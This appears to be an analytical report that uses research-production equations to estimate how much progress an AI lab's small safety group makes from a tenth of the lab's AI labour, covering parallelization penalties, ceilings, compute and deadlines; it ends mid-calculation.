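# How much progress a safety group gets from a small share of an AI lab's research labour

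## The question and the ideas it rests on

Companies that build advanced AI increasingly use their own AI systems to do research. If that continues, copies of a company's models will supply most of its research labour, and the company will have to divide them between capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful, and safety research, which aims to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. Suppose a lab assigns 100,000 copies to capabilities and 10,000 to safety. Does safety research advance a tenth as fast as capabilities research, or much faster than that?

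For bricklaying, the answer would be close to a tenth. But research has diminishing returns, so the 100,000th researcher on a problem adds less than the 10,000th. A small group therefore makes more progress per member than a large one, and much more if returns diminish steeply enough.

The "tenth" in this example is the labour ratio, s, which is the safety group's AI labour divided by that of the capabilities effort (all the rest of the lab's research). The safety group has 10,000 of the lab's 110,000 AI researchers, or about 9%. AI labour is the number of copies multiplied by their speed, so 1,000 copies that think ten times as fast count the same as 10,000 ordinary ones. This equivalence fails for some purposes, because a few fast researchers get in each other's way less than many slow ones. In the example, both groups run the same model at the same speed and differ only in numbers.

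The question has become practical because labs plan to rely on AI labour for safety. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI systems more and more in their safety work. She said none of them had stated what fraction of its AI labour would go to safety once AI was rapidly accelerating AI research, when competitive pressure would be greatest. She thought that if the plan failed, the most likely reason would be that the labs had redirected too little labour to safety, perhaps the equivalent of 100 human workers out of 100,000.

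*Ten people on the inside* (2025), by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a weak safety group in more detail. Shlegeris imagines a company in a great hurry where ten employees take the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI seriously and the company as a whole only says it does. The ten have little political capital and a small compute budget (he imagines a few per cent of the company's, which some commenters thought generous), so their measures must need few resources and must not make anyone else's work harder.

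Shlegeris thinks ten such people could reduce the risk substantially, but his reasons have little to do with the returns to research. In his scenario, they gather evidence of danger and put safety measures in place, as well as doing alignment research, which aims at AI systems that people can trust. One commenter objected that almost every useful measure affects other people's workflow. Diminishing returns don't answer that objection, because they affect how fast a group finds things out, not whether the company adopts what it finds. The scenario is also one case of a wider type. Greenblatt (2025) sorts strategies by the political will behind them in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. In his Plan D, a small internal team with minimal institutional support divides limited compute among ways of reducing risk.

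### Two kinds of diminishing returns

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, because it can do the same thing twice. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output. If two teams do the same work, the second team's paper is worth almost nothing.

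The parallelization penalty is the loss from adding researchers who work at the same time. Its two main causes are duplicated work and waiting for earlier steps to finish. Two painters finish a room sooner than one, but twenty will start repainting patches that others have already done, and any number of painters must let the first coat dry before applying the second. Trammell illustrates the waiting with the task of raising a robot factory's productivity. No number of extra engineers with today's tools could double it in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify, build and test each improvement, and it probably takes several rounds of this before the factory gets any better.

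The other kind of diminishing returns affects even a researcher who works alone, because the easy advances come first and later ones take more work. A household that wants to cut its heating bill by a tenth can turn down the thermostat. For the next tenth it has to seal the windows, and for the one after that it may have to insulate the walls. Extra people in the house do not bring back the easy savings. Economists describe the same pattern across whole fields as ideas getting harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of automated research, uses the common nicknames "stepping on toes" for the parallelization penalty and "fishing out" for the growing difficulty.

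The parallelization penalty and the growing difficulty of discoveries each favour a small safety group for a different reason. The parallelization penalty depends on how many researchers are working now, so the larger effort loses more to it. The growing difficulty depends on how far a field has already come, so a safety group avoids part of it only by being behind, with easy discoveries still to make. This assumes that such discoveries exist in safety and that a small group can recognise them.

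The penalty among AI researchers may differ in size from the penalty among human ones. Some of the human penalty may not come from working in parallel. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent effect to the most able people going into research first, which lowers average ability as the profession grows. Average ability does not fall this way among identical copies of a model. The copies can also share code and experiment logs without years of training, as Trammell notes. But he adds that they share biases too, and a hundred researchers who would all try the same thing first are worth much less than a hundred who would try different things. Experiments are needed to find out which of these effects is larger.

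### The research equation

Growth economists put both kinds of diminishing returns into one equation:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · R^λ

- A is the level the field has reached. For a chess program it could be efficiency: how much less computing the current version needs than an old one to play equally well.
- dA/dt is the rate at which that level is rising at a given moment.
- R is the research input at that moment. In the example it is the number of AI researchers.
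- θ (theta) is a constant for how productive research in the field is, in whatever units A and R have.
- λ (lambda), the parallelization exponent, covers the first kind of diminishing returns.
- β (beta), the difficulty exponent, covers the second.

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain total factor productivity, the part of an economy's output that the amounts of labour and capital it uses do not account for. Researchers have since applied it to particular technologies, including computer hardware and software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which surveys ways to estimate the equation's parameters, calls it the Jones law of motion.

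λ is the easier exponent to read. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress per day, and there is no penalty. At λ = 0 extra researchers make no difference. In between, doubling the researchers multiplies the rate by 2^λ. With λ = 0.75, the value that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adopts for its calculations, a hundred times as many researchers speed up progress about thirty times.

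To read β it helps to divide both sides by A, which gives the form that Erdil and colleagues use:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

The left side is now proportional growth, as in "3% a year". Each time A doubles, proportional growth falls by a factor of 2^β unless research input rises to make up for it. If β is 0, ideas get no harder to find, and a constant research staff produces steady exponential growth. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model is this case, with λ equal to 1. If β is 1, a constant staff takes twice as long to achieve each doubling as the one before.

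Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use φ (phi) for 1−β, so ideas get harder to find when φ is below 1. They also change the model itself by splitting R into two inputs, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, which they combine before applying λ. Using AI labour alone for R assumes that a shortage of experiment compute does not slow researchers down, but it may well slow a safety group with a small compute budget.

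The equation leaves out a second limit, a cap on the rate of progress. As long as λ is above zero, enough researchers can produce any rate. Trammell considers this implausible, for the reason his robot factory example illustrates.

Dividing one exponent by the other gives the returns to research:

r = λ / β

When research input and technology both grow exponentially, r is technology's growth rate divided by research input's growth rate. Each doubling of cumulative research input then comes with r doublings of technology, so technology improves by about 41% if r = 0.5 and quadruples if r = 2. This is exact only under steady growth. A group of fixed size can also double its cumulative input by working for twice as long, but this adds no crowding, so over a long run the group gets 1/β doublings of technology instead of λ/β.

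Much of the interest in r comes from the debate about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional hardware. In the simplest models, such an explosion needs r above 1, meaning that doubling the research must more than double the technology. But r alone is not enough to answer the safety group's question. If λ and β are both 1 in one field and both 0.5 in another, r is 1 in both fields. Yet ten times the staff makes ten times the progress per day in the first field and only about three times in the second.

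The two exponents are hard to tell apart in historical data, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges for the economy as a whole. If a field's workforce keeps growing while its rate of progress stays constant, the newcomers may be duplicating one another's work, or the problems may have become harder, or both.

### Three meanings of progress

"More than a tenth of the progress" can refer to a group's current rate of progress, the level it has reached after a given time, or the time it needs to reach a fixed goal. These measures can give quite different answers for the same two groups.

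The comparison also needs a common scale, which capabilities and safety lack. Nobody can say how large a gain in chess efficiency equals one reliable method of detecting deception in an AI system. A cleaner comparison is between the safety group and an imaginary group ten times its size working on the same safety problems.

Suppose two groups start at level 1, and the smaller has a tenth of the larger one's labour. After a year the larger group has reached level 8 and the smaller one level 4, which the larger group passed after about three months. (The numbers are invented, but they fit the equation with β = 2 and λ a little above 0.6.) The smaller group's level is half the larger group's, but it took about four times as long to reach level 4. Its rate of progress was about a quarter of the larger group's at the start of the year and about half at the end, because the larger group had by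 then moved on to harder problems. So a tenth of the labour can correctly be said to produce either a quarter or half of the progress, depending on the measure.

Another weakness of the level comparison is that it depends on the choice of scale. Erdil and colleagues note that it may be unclear whether A should be some measure of efficiency, its logarithm or its exponential. If the larger group's level doubles three times and the smaller group's doubles twice, the smaller group has made two thirds as much progress counted in doublings, but has reached only half the level. The time comparison doesn't depend on the scale, because the date on which each group passes a milestone is the same whatever number is attached to that milestone.

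Which meaning matters depends on what the safety work is for. If a lab needs a particular method before its systems become dangerous, the time to reach a fixed goal matters more. If the method lies at level 4 and the danger arrives after six months, the smaller group will by then have reached about level 2.9, nearly three quarters of the way, but it will not have the method. By contrast, each of the low-effort measures in *Ten people on the inside* might remove some of the risk by itself, so partial progress is worth something and the level reached by a given date matters more.

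## What a tenth of the labour buys in the standard model

The research equation gives an exact ratio for each of the three meanings of progress. In the simplest case, safety and capabilities research share the same θ, λ and β, both groups start at the same level, and only labour limits them. The capabilities effort then behaves like the imaginary safety group of ten times the size, so one calculation covers both comparisons. The ratios and examples below are this report's own calculations from the equation, except where a paper is credited.

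*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes growth models by Jones (2016) and Aschenbrenner (2020) in which inventors can work on either conventional or safety technology. As people in those models grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so society moves effort towards safety. Here, the lab keeps the safety group's share of labour, s, fixed at 0.1.

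### The rate of progress

Let the capabilities effort have R researchers and the safety group s times as many. While both are at level A, their rates of progress are:

- capabilities effort: θ · A^(1−β) · R^λ
- safety group: θ · A^(1−β) · (sR)^λ

Dividing the safety group's rate of progress by the capabilities effort's cancels θ, A and R and leaves s^λ. With λ = 0.5 and s = 0.1, this ratio is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32, so a group with a tenth of the labour makes nearly a third as much progress per day.

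| λ | Safety group's rate (larger group = 1) | Progress per researcher (larger group = 1) | Time to a fixed goal (larger group = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 6.3 | 1.6 |

At λ = 0.75, the value that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adopts, the rate would be 0.18. The argument for the small group therefore depends entirely on how far λ is below 1, and the group's advantage is modest if the parallelization penalty is.

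A smaller group needs 2^(−1/λ) times the labour of a larger one to move at half its speed. That is 37% of the larger group's labour at λ = 0.7, 25% at λ = 0.5 and 10% at λ = 0.3.

### The time to a fixed goal

The ratio s^λ compares two groups at the same level, and they do not stay at the same level for long. To find out how long each needs to reach a given goal, collect everything that involves A on one side of the equation:

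A^(β−1) · dA = θ · R^λ · dt

Then add up both sides from the starting level A₀ to the goal A₁, with labour constant over the whole time T:

(A₁^β − A₀^β) / β = θ · R^λ · T

Erdil and colleagues solve the equation the same way and allow labour to vary over time. The left side measures how much research the goal requires, which is the same for both groups because they share a starting point and a goal. So T is proportional to 1/R^λ, and a group with a tenth of the labour takes 10^λ times as long. The last column of the table lists the results.

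The difficulty exponent β has dropped out because it increases the work needed to reach the goal by the same proportion for both groups. (If β is 0, the left side becomes ln(A₁/A₀), which is also the same for both.) "Ideas getting harder to find" therefore does not by itself bring the time a small group needs any closer to the time a large one needs.

If the later steps of a project turn out to be harder, the safety group falls further behind. Suppose the larger group needs 6 months for some safety method, and λ is 0.5. The safety group needs 19 months, which puts it 13 months behind the larger group. If harder later steps mean that the larger group needs 12 months, the safety group needs 38 and is 26 months behind.

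The small group still uses less labour to get the method. 10,000 copies working for 19 months use 190,000 copy-months, while 100,000 copies working for 6 months use 600,000. Most of the case for a larger safety group depends on a deadline, and a lab without one would do well to keep the group small.

### The level after a long time

The same solution gives the level that a group has reached after time t:

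A^β = A₀^β + β · θ · R^λ · t

After a long time the starting level no longer matters, and A is close to (β · θ · R^λ · t)^(1/β). Dividing the safety group's level by the larger group's leaves s^(λ/β), which is s^r. The returns to research now decide the matter, and β counts after all:

- r = 0.5: the safety group's level is 0.32 of the larger group's.
- r = 1: it is 0.10.
- r = 1.2: it is 0.063.
- r = 2: it is 0.01.

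In the example where two groups reach levels 8 and 4 after a year, r is about 0.31. The ratio of their levels is one half, which is already close to its long-run value of 0.49.

A tenth of the labour yields more than a tenth of the level only if r is below 1. But the simplest condition for a software intelligence explosion is r above 1, so anyone who expects an explosion can't easily also expect a tenth of the labour to yield more than a tenth of the level. The research organisation Forethought illustrates the condition with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers AI software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down.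 If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on. These times add up to 8 months, at which point the toy model gives infinite progress. The two cases are separated by r = 1, where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

More elaborate models set stricter conditions for an explosion. Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI models AI systems that can perform only some research tasks (Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). An explosion then requires both that efficiency improves fast enough on the tasks AI can already do, which is the r above 1 condition again, and that AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Whitfill and Wu show that if labour cannot make up for a shortage of experiment compute, an explosion requires β to be below 0, meaning that ideas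 get easier to find. This is stricter than r above 1, which only requires β to be smaller than λ. These results do not restore the advantage on levels.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can still claim that a small group's rate of progress is more than proportional to its labour, and its time to a goal correspondingly shorter, since these depend only on λ. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is 1.2. A safety group with a tenth of the labour then works at half the larger group's rate when both are at the same level, and takes twice as long to reach any fixed goal, but in the long run its level falls to 6% of the larger group's. The advantage in rates and times requires a low λ, however, and some explosion models leave out the parallelization penalty. In Forethought's toy model, each AI researcher writes one paper a month however many researchers there are, so λ is 1 and a tenth of the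 labour makes exactly a tenth of the progress per day.

The ratio of the two groups' levels can also take a long time to approach its long-run value, s^r. Both groups start at the same level, so the ratio begins at 1 and falls gradually. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is again 1.2, but the larger group has to improve about 130-fold before the safety group's level drops below a tenth of the larger group's. If safety needs much less improvement than that, s^r is too pessimistic.

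Over such a range, the exact form of the equation matters a good deal. Forethought defends its use of r partly with the theoretical argument that each idea improves a technology by some proportion. It also cites experience curves, in which the cost of making aircraft, ships or solar panels falls by a roughly steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. Forethought concedes that most of this evidence is speculative or indirect, and experience curves describe production rather than research. The result for times depends less on the equation's form than the result for levels does. If progress is R^λ multiplied by any function of the level, that function cancels in the same way as A^(1−β).

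### When both groups' labour grows

No lab expects to keep its AI labour constant. Suppose that labour grows exponentially at rate g in both groups while s stays at 0.1. The total research that the larger group has done by time t, after the parallelization penalty, is the sum of R^λ over that time:

R₀^λ · (e^(λgt) − 1) / (λg)

Once labour has grown many times over, the 1 is negligible. For the safety group the total is smaller by the factor 0.1^λ, and this factor can go into the exponent:

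0.1^λ · e^(λgt) = e^(λg · (t − ln(10)/g))

The safety group's total trails the larger group's by a constant ln(10)/g, the time labour takes to double about 3.3 times. Neither λ nor β affects this delay. The safety group trails by this much because it has as many researchers today as the larger group had 3.3 doublings ago, and under fast exponential growth most of the research either group has ever done is recent.

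The delay is 20 months if labour doubles every six months, and a little over three months if it doubles every month. Rapid growth in AI labour therefore shortens the wait for a safety result more than any plausible value of λ does. But in those three months the lab's AI labour grows tenfold, and its systems may change a great deal.

The delay builds up gradually, and its length depends on λ while it does. If labour doubles every six months and the larger group reaches a goal after a year, the safety group needs 30 months to reach it when λ is 1, 25 months when λ is 0.5 and 18 months when λ is 0.2. With constant labour and λ = 0.5, it would need 38 months.

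Under steady growth, both groups' levels also rise by the same percentage each month. A safety group that reported only its percentage growth would look as productive as a group ten times its size.

### When capabilities research supplies the labour

So far the growth in labour has come from outside the model. In a lab where AI systems do the research, much of it comes from the capabilities effort, which makes AI researchers better and cheaper to run when it succeeds. The safety group also gains because it uses the same AI systems, but its own progress doesn't add to its labour in this way.

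Let C be the level of capabilities and S the level of safety, both starting at 1, and let N be the capabilities effort's labour, which rises with C in any way at all:

- dC/dt = θ · C^(1−β) · N^λ
- dS/dt = θ · S^(1−β) · (sN)^λ

Dividing the safety equation by the capabilities equation removes both time and N:

dS/dC = s^λ · (S/C)^(1−β)

Adding this up from the start gives the level of safety at each level of capabilities:

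S^β − 1 = s^λ · (C^β − 1)

With λ and β both at 0.5, safety has improved 2.8-fold by the time capabilities have improved tenfold, and about 15-fold by the time they have improved a hundredfold. In the long run the ratio of safety to capabilities is again s^r. The speed of the feedback doesn't change these results, because the extra labour speeds up both fields alike. Safety research gets equally far whether capabilities take five years or five months to improve a hundredfold.

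This depends on the safety group getting its share of the new labour. Suppose instead that its labour stays fixed while the capabilities effort's labour grows in proportion to C. If r is above 1, capabilities growth keeps accelerating, but the safety group makes only limited further progress. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, its level never exceeds about five times the starting level, however much capabilities grow. For a group like the one in *Ten people on the inside*, a promise of a constant proportion of AI labour would be worth much more than a promise of a constant amount.

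*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if new AI systems replace old ones twice as quickly, safety researchers have only half as long to use systems at any given level of capability. In the equation, this lost time matters only if the extra speed comes from something the safety group doesn't share. If both groups' labour grows enough to double their rates of progress, the safety group has half the time at each capability level but works twice as fast, so it makes the same progress at each level as before.

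Suppose instead that the lab doubles the pace of capabilities with a resource that only the capabilities effort gets. The safety group then has half as much time for each step and makes half as much progress, as measured by S^β. Because returns to labour diminish steeply, the group would need 2^(1/λ) times as much labour to make up for the lost time, which is four times as much at λ = 0.5 and ten times at λ = 0.3. Competition may well favour capabilities in this way, since *Against racing to AGI* also predicts that it will draw human and AI labour away from safety.

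### What it costs to move labour

A lab with 100,000 capabilities researchers and 10,000 safety researchers can double its safety group by moving 10,000 copies from capabilities to safety. The capabilities effort loses a tenth of its labour, so its rate of progress falls to 0.9^λ of what it was, while the safety group's rate rises by a factor of 2^λ.

| λ | Safety group's gain from twice the labour | Capabilities effort's loss from giving up a tenth | Labour the safety group needs to double its rate |
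|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 62% | 7% | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 41% | 5% | 4 times |
| 0.4 | 32% | 4% | 5.7 times |
| 0.3 | 23% | 3% | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 15% | 2% | 32 times |

A low λ means that returns to labour diminish steeply. It therefore supports both the argument that a safety group can manage with a tenth of the labour and the argument that the capabilities effort would lose little by giving up another tenth. At λ = 0.4, a safety group with a tenth of the labour already works at 40% of the capabilities effort's rate. Doubling its labour would make it only 32% faster, but would slow the capabilities effort by only 4%.

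Moving 1% of the capabilities effort's labour to the safety group raises the group's labour by 10%. For small transfers like this, the group's percentage gain in speed is about ten times the capabilities effort's percentage loss, whatever λ is, because a lower λ shrinks both by about the same proportion.

Two recent models of how a lab divides its computing power use an exponent of one half. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a lab splits its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Halving the research share cuts the pace of capability progress to 71% of what it was. In the baseline of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), capability research gets 50% of compute and safety research gets 5%, a tenth as much. AI then takes 18 months to go from automating coding to surpassing human scientists in every field.

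The paper's own figures don't include an estimate in calendar time, but one can be derived from the baseline model, in which research capacity doubles every year at a fixed share of compute. Moving five percentage points from capability research to safety research would double the safety share and slow capability progress by 5%, a delay of about 18 days over the whole period. Halving capability research would lengthen the 18 months to about 22. The models' exponents are assumptions, not measurements. They also apply to compute of all kinds, including experiments, so they are not direct evidence about λ for labour.

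A lab can get the extra safety labour by taking compute from customers instead of from capability research. This costs the company revenue but leaves the pace of capabilities unchanged. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is mainly about the choice between these two sources of compute.

### Safety has no agreed scale

The choice of scale affects r as well as the levels. Suppose one researcher measures safety by A and another measures the same discoveries by B = A². Rewriting the research equation in terms of B halves β and changes θ but leaves λ unchanged, so r doubles. If the safety group's level is 0.32 of the larger group's on the A scale, it is 0.10 on the B scale.

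Tadepalli notes that the level of AI technology has no natural units, and so measures capabilities by how much automated research labour a given amount of compute supplies. This is a sensible scale for testing whether r is above 1, because the quantity that doubles is the one that feeds back into research. Safety research has no such feedback to single out one scale, so whether its r is above or below 1 may depend on the choice of unit rather than on the field itself.

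Erdil and colleagues suggest using the scale on which exponentially growing input would eventually produce exponentially growing output. This rule would exclude the logarithm of a good scale, but it would not distinguish between A and A², because if one grows exponentially, so does the other. Also, nobody has a long series of safety measurements to apply the rule to.

Existing measurements of safety progress may be measuring capabilities instead. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that companies can present capabilities gains as safety gains by reporting safety metrics that correlate with capabilities. It recommends reporting how strongly every new safety evaluation correlates with capabilities. If a safety group seemed to be keeping up with the capabilities effort on such a metric, the gains might come from the capabilities effort's work.

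Hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe, is a better candidate for a unit of safety progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models safety research as building up knowledge that scales down the hazard from every later AI model. Without protection, the hazard from the final AI model is about 57 times the permitted ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

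Measured in halvings of the risk, "a third of the progress" might be worth little. Suppose a group ten times the size would achieve all 5.8 halvings just in time, with constant labour and equal work for each halving. At λ = 0.5, the safety group achieves 1.8 halvings by the same date. That reduces the risk by a factor of 3.6, when the goal was a factor of 57, and leaves it at about 16 times the ceiling.

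Gan's main concern is that nobody knows how productive safety research is. The research equation represents this productivity as θ, which cancelled in every comparison above because both groups had the same value. But θ does affect whether a group finishes by a given date. A group that works half as fast as one ten times its size may still finish years early if safety turns out to be easy, and if safety is hard enough, the larger group would also be too late.

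### Fixed goals and rising requirements

A lab may need a single safety method that keeps working once found, or it may need to keep improving safety as its systems become more capable.

Suppose first that the safety group has a fixed goal of safety level 4, and that the danger begins when capabilities reach level 10. With β = 1 and shared feedback from capabilities, the relation between S and C implies that the group reaches its goal when capabilities are at level 31 if λ is 1, 10.5 if λ is 0.5, and 7 if λ is 0.3. The group is therefore far too late without a parallelization penalty, just too late with a moderate one, and in time with a severe one. A higher difficulty exponent β also helps the small group here, unlike in the comparison of times. With λ = 0.5, capabilities are at level 17 when the group reaches its goal if β is 0.5, but only at level 7 if β is 2, because growing difficulty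 also slows the capabilities effort, which has further to go.

The goal may not stay fixed. *Safetywashing* describes safety as a set of requirements that changes as models grow, because some problems disappear while others get worse or appear for the first time. A toy model by Joe Carlsmith, described in *Against racing to AGI*, shows how the requirement rises with capability. It defines an actor's safety range as the highest level of capability that the actor can develop or deploy safely, and its capability frontier as the level it has reached so far. The actor is safe only while its safety range is above its capability frontier.

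If the safety range follows the same research equation, a safety group with less labour than the capabilities researchers cannot keep the range ahead of the frontier indefinitely. With β = 1, each step in capabilities extends the range by s^λ of a step, which is less than a full step for any λ above zero. A safety group that starts with a range four times the frontier loses its lead when capabilities have grown 4.3-fold if λ is 1, 5.4-fold if λ is 0.5 and 7-fold if λ is 0.3. Diminishing returns give the lab some time to slow capabilities down or increase the safety group's share.

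The required level of safety might also rise more slowly than capabilities. Suppose it equals the square root of capabilities, so that a hundredfold gain in capabilities requires a tenfold gain in safety. With β = 1, equal starting levels and λ = 1, the safety group falls behind at once and doesn't catch up until capabilities have grown 81-fold. With λ = 0.5, it catches up when capabilities have grown 4.7-fold, and with λ = 0.3 it never falls behind.

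## How a ceiling on parallel work and scarce experiment compute change the result

The ratio s^λ assumes that a research effort can always find something useful for one more researcher to do, and that researchers need nothing except time. With 100,000 AI researchers, both assumptions are doubtful. Dropping the first usually helps a small safety group, while dropping the second can help or hurt it, depending on how much computing power the group gets for experiments.

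### The parallelization ceiling

Trammell replaces research input with *effective* research input, which is the smaller of two quantities. One is the raw input R. The other is the parallelization ceiling, P: the most input that a field can use productively at one time with its present tools. In the research equation, this gives:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · min(R, P)^λ

The ceiling on parallel work makes no difference until a project reaches it, after which extra researchers add nothing. Better tools can raise the ceiling. Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more of them at once.

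The ceiling has much the same causes as the parallelization penalty. One is waiting for experiments to finish, which Trammell calls the serial depth of experiments. More chips allow more training runs at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each run. The other is coordination, because researchers have to avoid duplicating one another's plans and then combine their results. Copies of a model share information easily, so Trammell expects the ceiling to rise sharply when AI takes over from human researchers, but not disappear.

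Even with far more chips, researchers could not run every conceivable experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit, which has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in many times the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose their experiments, and they often need the result of one to choose the next.

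When some experiments have to run one after another, the ratio between a small group's completion time and a large group's shrinks, but the gap in months stays the same. Suppose a safety method needs three months of these serial experiments, plus other work that a large group could share out and finish in three more months. With λ = 0.5, a group with a tenth of the labour takes the same three months over the experiments and 9.5 months over the shared work. It needs 12.5 months in total against the large group's 6, or about twice as long. Without the serial experiments, it would take 3.2 times as long as the large group but still finish 6.5 months later.

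The ceiling has a larger effect. Suppose the capabilities effort has 100 units of AI labour and the safety group has 10 (illustrative numbers, not Trammell's). If both fields have a ceiling of 25 units, the capabilities effort can use only a quarter of its labour, so the safety group has 0.4 times as much usable labour as the capabilities effort, instead of 0.1 times. The exponent λ still applies to the usable labour, so at λ = 0.5 the safety group progresses at 0.63 times the capabilities effort's rate instead of 0.32 times. With a ceiling of 10 or less, the two groups progress equally fast.

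This assumes that the two fields have the same ceiling. If the ceiling in safety is only 2.5, the safety group can use 2.5 units against the capabilities effort's 25, so the ratio is 0.1 again and giving the group more labour would achieve nothing. A lower ceiling in safety is quite possible. Coordination tools like agent teams should work in any field, so the safety group can adopt them from the capabilities effort. But serial depth depends on a field's own experiments, and testing whether a model's behaviour drifts over months of use takes months.

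An abrupt ceiling is also unrealistic. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes a smoother version, also by Trammell, in which each extra researcher adds less as the effort approaches a limit, which rises as the software improves. A simple curve of this kind sets effective input at R · P / (R + P), which is close to R when labour is scarce and close to P when it is abundant. The table gives the ratio of the safety group's effective input to the capabilities effort's, for labour of 10 and 100, before applying λ.

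| Ceiling in both fields | Ratio with an abrupt ceiling | Ratio with a gradual ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

With a gradual ceiling, the small group starts to benefit earlier but never quite draws level.

The gradual version also strengthens the case for moving labour to safety. With a ceiling of 25 and λ = 1, moving 10 units from capabilities to safety raises the safety group's effective input by 56% and lowers the capabilities effort's by about 2%. The percentage gain is about 25 times the percentage loss. Without a ceiling, the same transfer gives a gain of 100% and a loss of 10%, a ratio of only 10. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests another mechanism with a similar effect. A fast-growing population of AI researchers could take on the easily divided tasks first, leaving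 later arrivals only work that is hard to divide. In that case λ is lower for a large effort than for a small one, and crowding in the capabilities effort is no evidence that the safety group is crowded too.

### When labour outgrows the ceiling

Whether a ceiling matters in the long run depends on how fast it rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases, with an intelligence explosion in mind:

- The ceiling rises at least as fast as effective research input. It then never gets in the way, and the standard model holds.
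- The ceiling rises faster than the technology itself but more slowly than research input. An explosion still happens, but later ones in the series of improvements come more slowly than in the standard model.
- The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automating research may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

In the first case, a safety group that starts below the ceiling stays at s^λ. In the other two, labour eventually outgrows the ceiling, first in the capabilities effort and then in the safety group. If both fields have the same ceiling, the ratio of effective inputs rises from 0.1 to 1. For example, if the capabilities effort starts with 100 units of labour, the safety group with 10, and the ceiling is 25, with labour doubling every six months and the ceiling every year, the safety group reaches the ceiling after about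 16 months. Both groups can then use the same amount of labour, but the capabilities effort keeps the lead it has built up by then.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from past research. Trammell thinks tools for dividing up work have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more than the ceiling did, so historical data would mostly describe fields below their ceilings. He says the question has barely been studied and proposes measuring the ceiling by assigning more and more AI agents to one problem.

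The safety group's advantage also depends on the lab not noticing the ceiling. A lab that knew capabilities research could use only 25 of its 100 units would assign it 25 and sell the rest of the computing time to customers. If the safety group kept its 10 units, the ratio would still be 0.4. If the lab's rule gave safety a tenth of whatever capabilities research received, the group would shrink to 2.5 units and the ratio would return to 0.1. A share of the lab's total compute would therefore protect the group better than a share of its research labour.

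Automation speeds up research in other ways besides adding more copies. Trammell expects individual AI systems to develop better research judgement much faster than humans can, and thinks fine-tuning could eventually make a team of AI systems more varied in its thinking than a human team. A ceiling on the number of useful researchers doesn't prevent either improvement, and a safety group that runs the lab's best model gets the better judgement without a larger share of labour.

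### Experiment compute as a second input

AI research also needs experiment compute. To combine it with labour, economists commonly use a function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [α · K^ρ + (1−α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- L is AI labour and K is experiment compute, each measured here as a fraction of what the capabilities effort has.
- α (alpha) is the weight of experiment compute, between 0 and 1.
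- ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other.

F replaces R in the research equation, so the rate of progress is proportional to F^λ. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that wants the cheapest mix of inputs increases its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so enough clever researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, for example by designing better experiments, running them on smaller models or stopping unpromising ones early. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and progress with a fixed amount of compute approaches a maximum however much labour a lab adds. Similarly, if a bakery has one small oven, extra bakers can shape the loaves sooner and pack the oven more tightly, but eventually the oven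 limits the number of loaves. At σ = 1 the function simplifies to the Cobb-Douglas form, K^α · L^(1−α), in which labour can always replace compute, but each further unit of compute takes more labour to replace.

Consider a safety group that has a tenth of the capabilities effort's labour but only a hundredth of its experiment compute. With the Cobb-Douglas form, equal weights and λ = 0.5, its rate of progress is:

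(0.01^0.5 · 0.1^0.5)^0.5 ≈ 0.18

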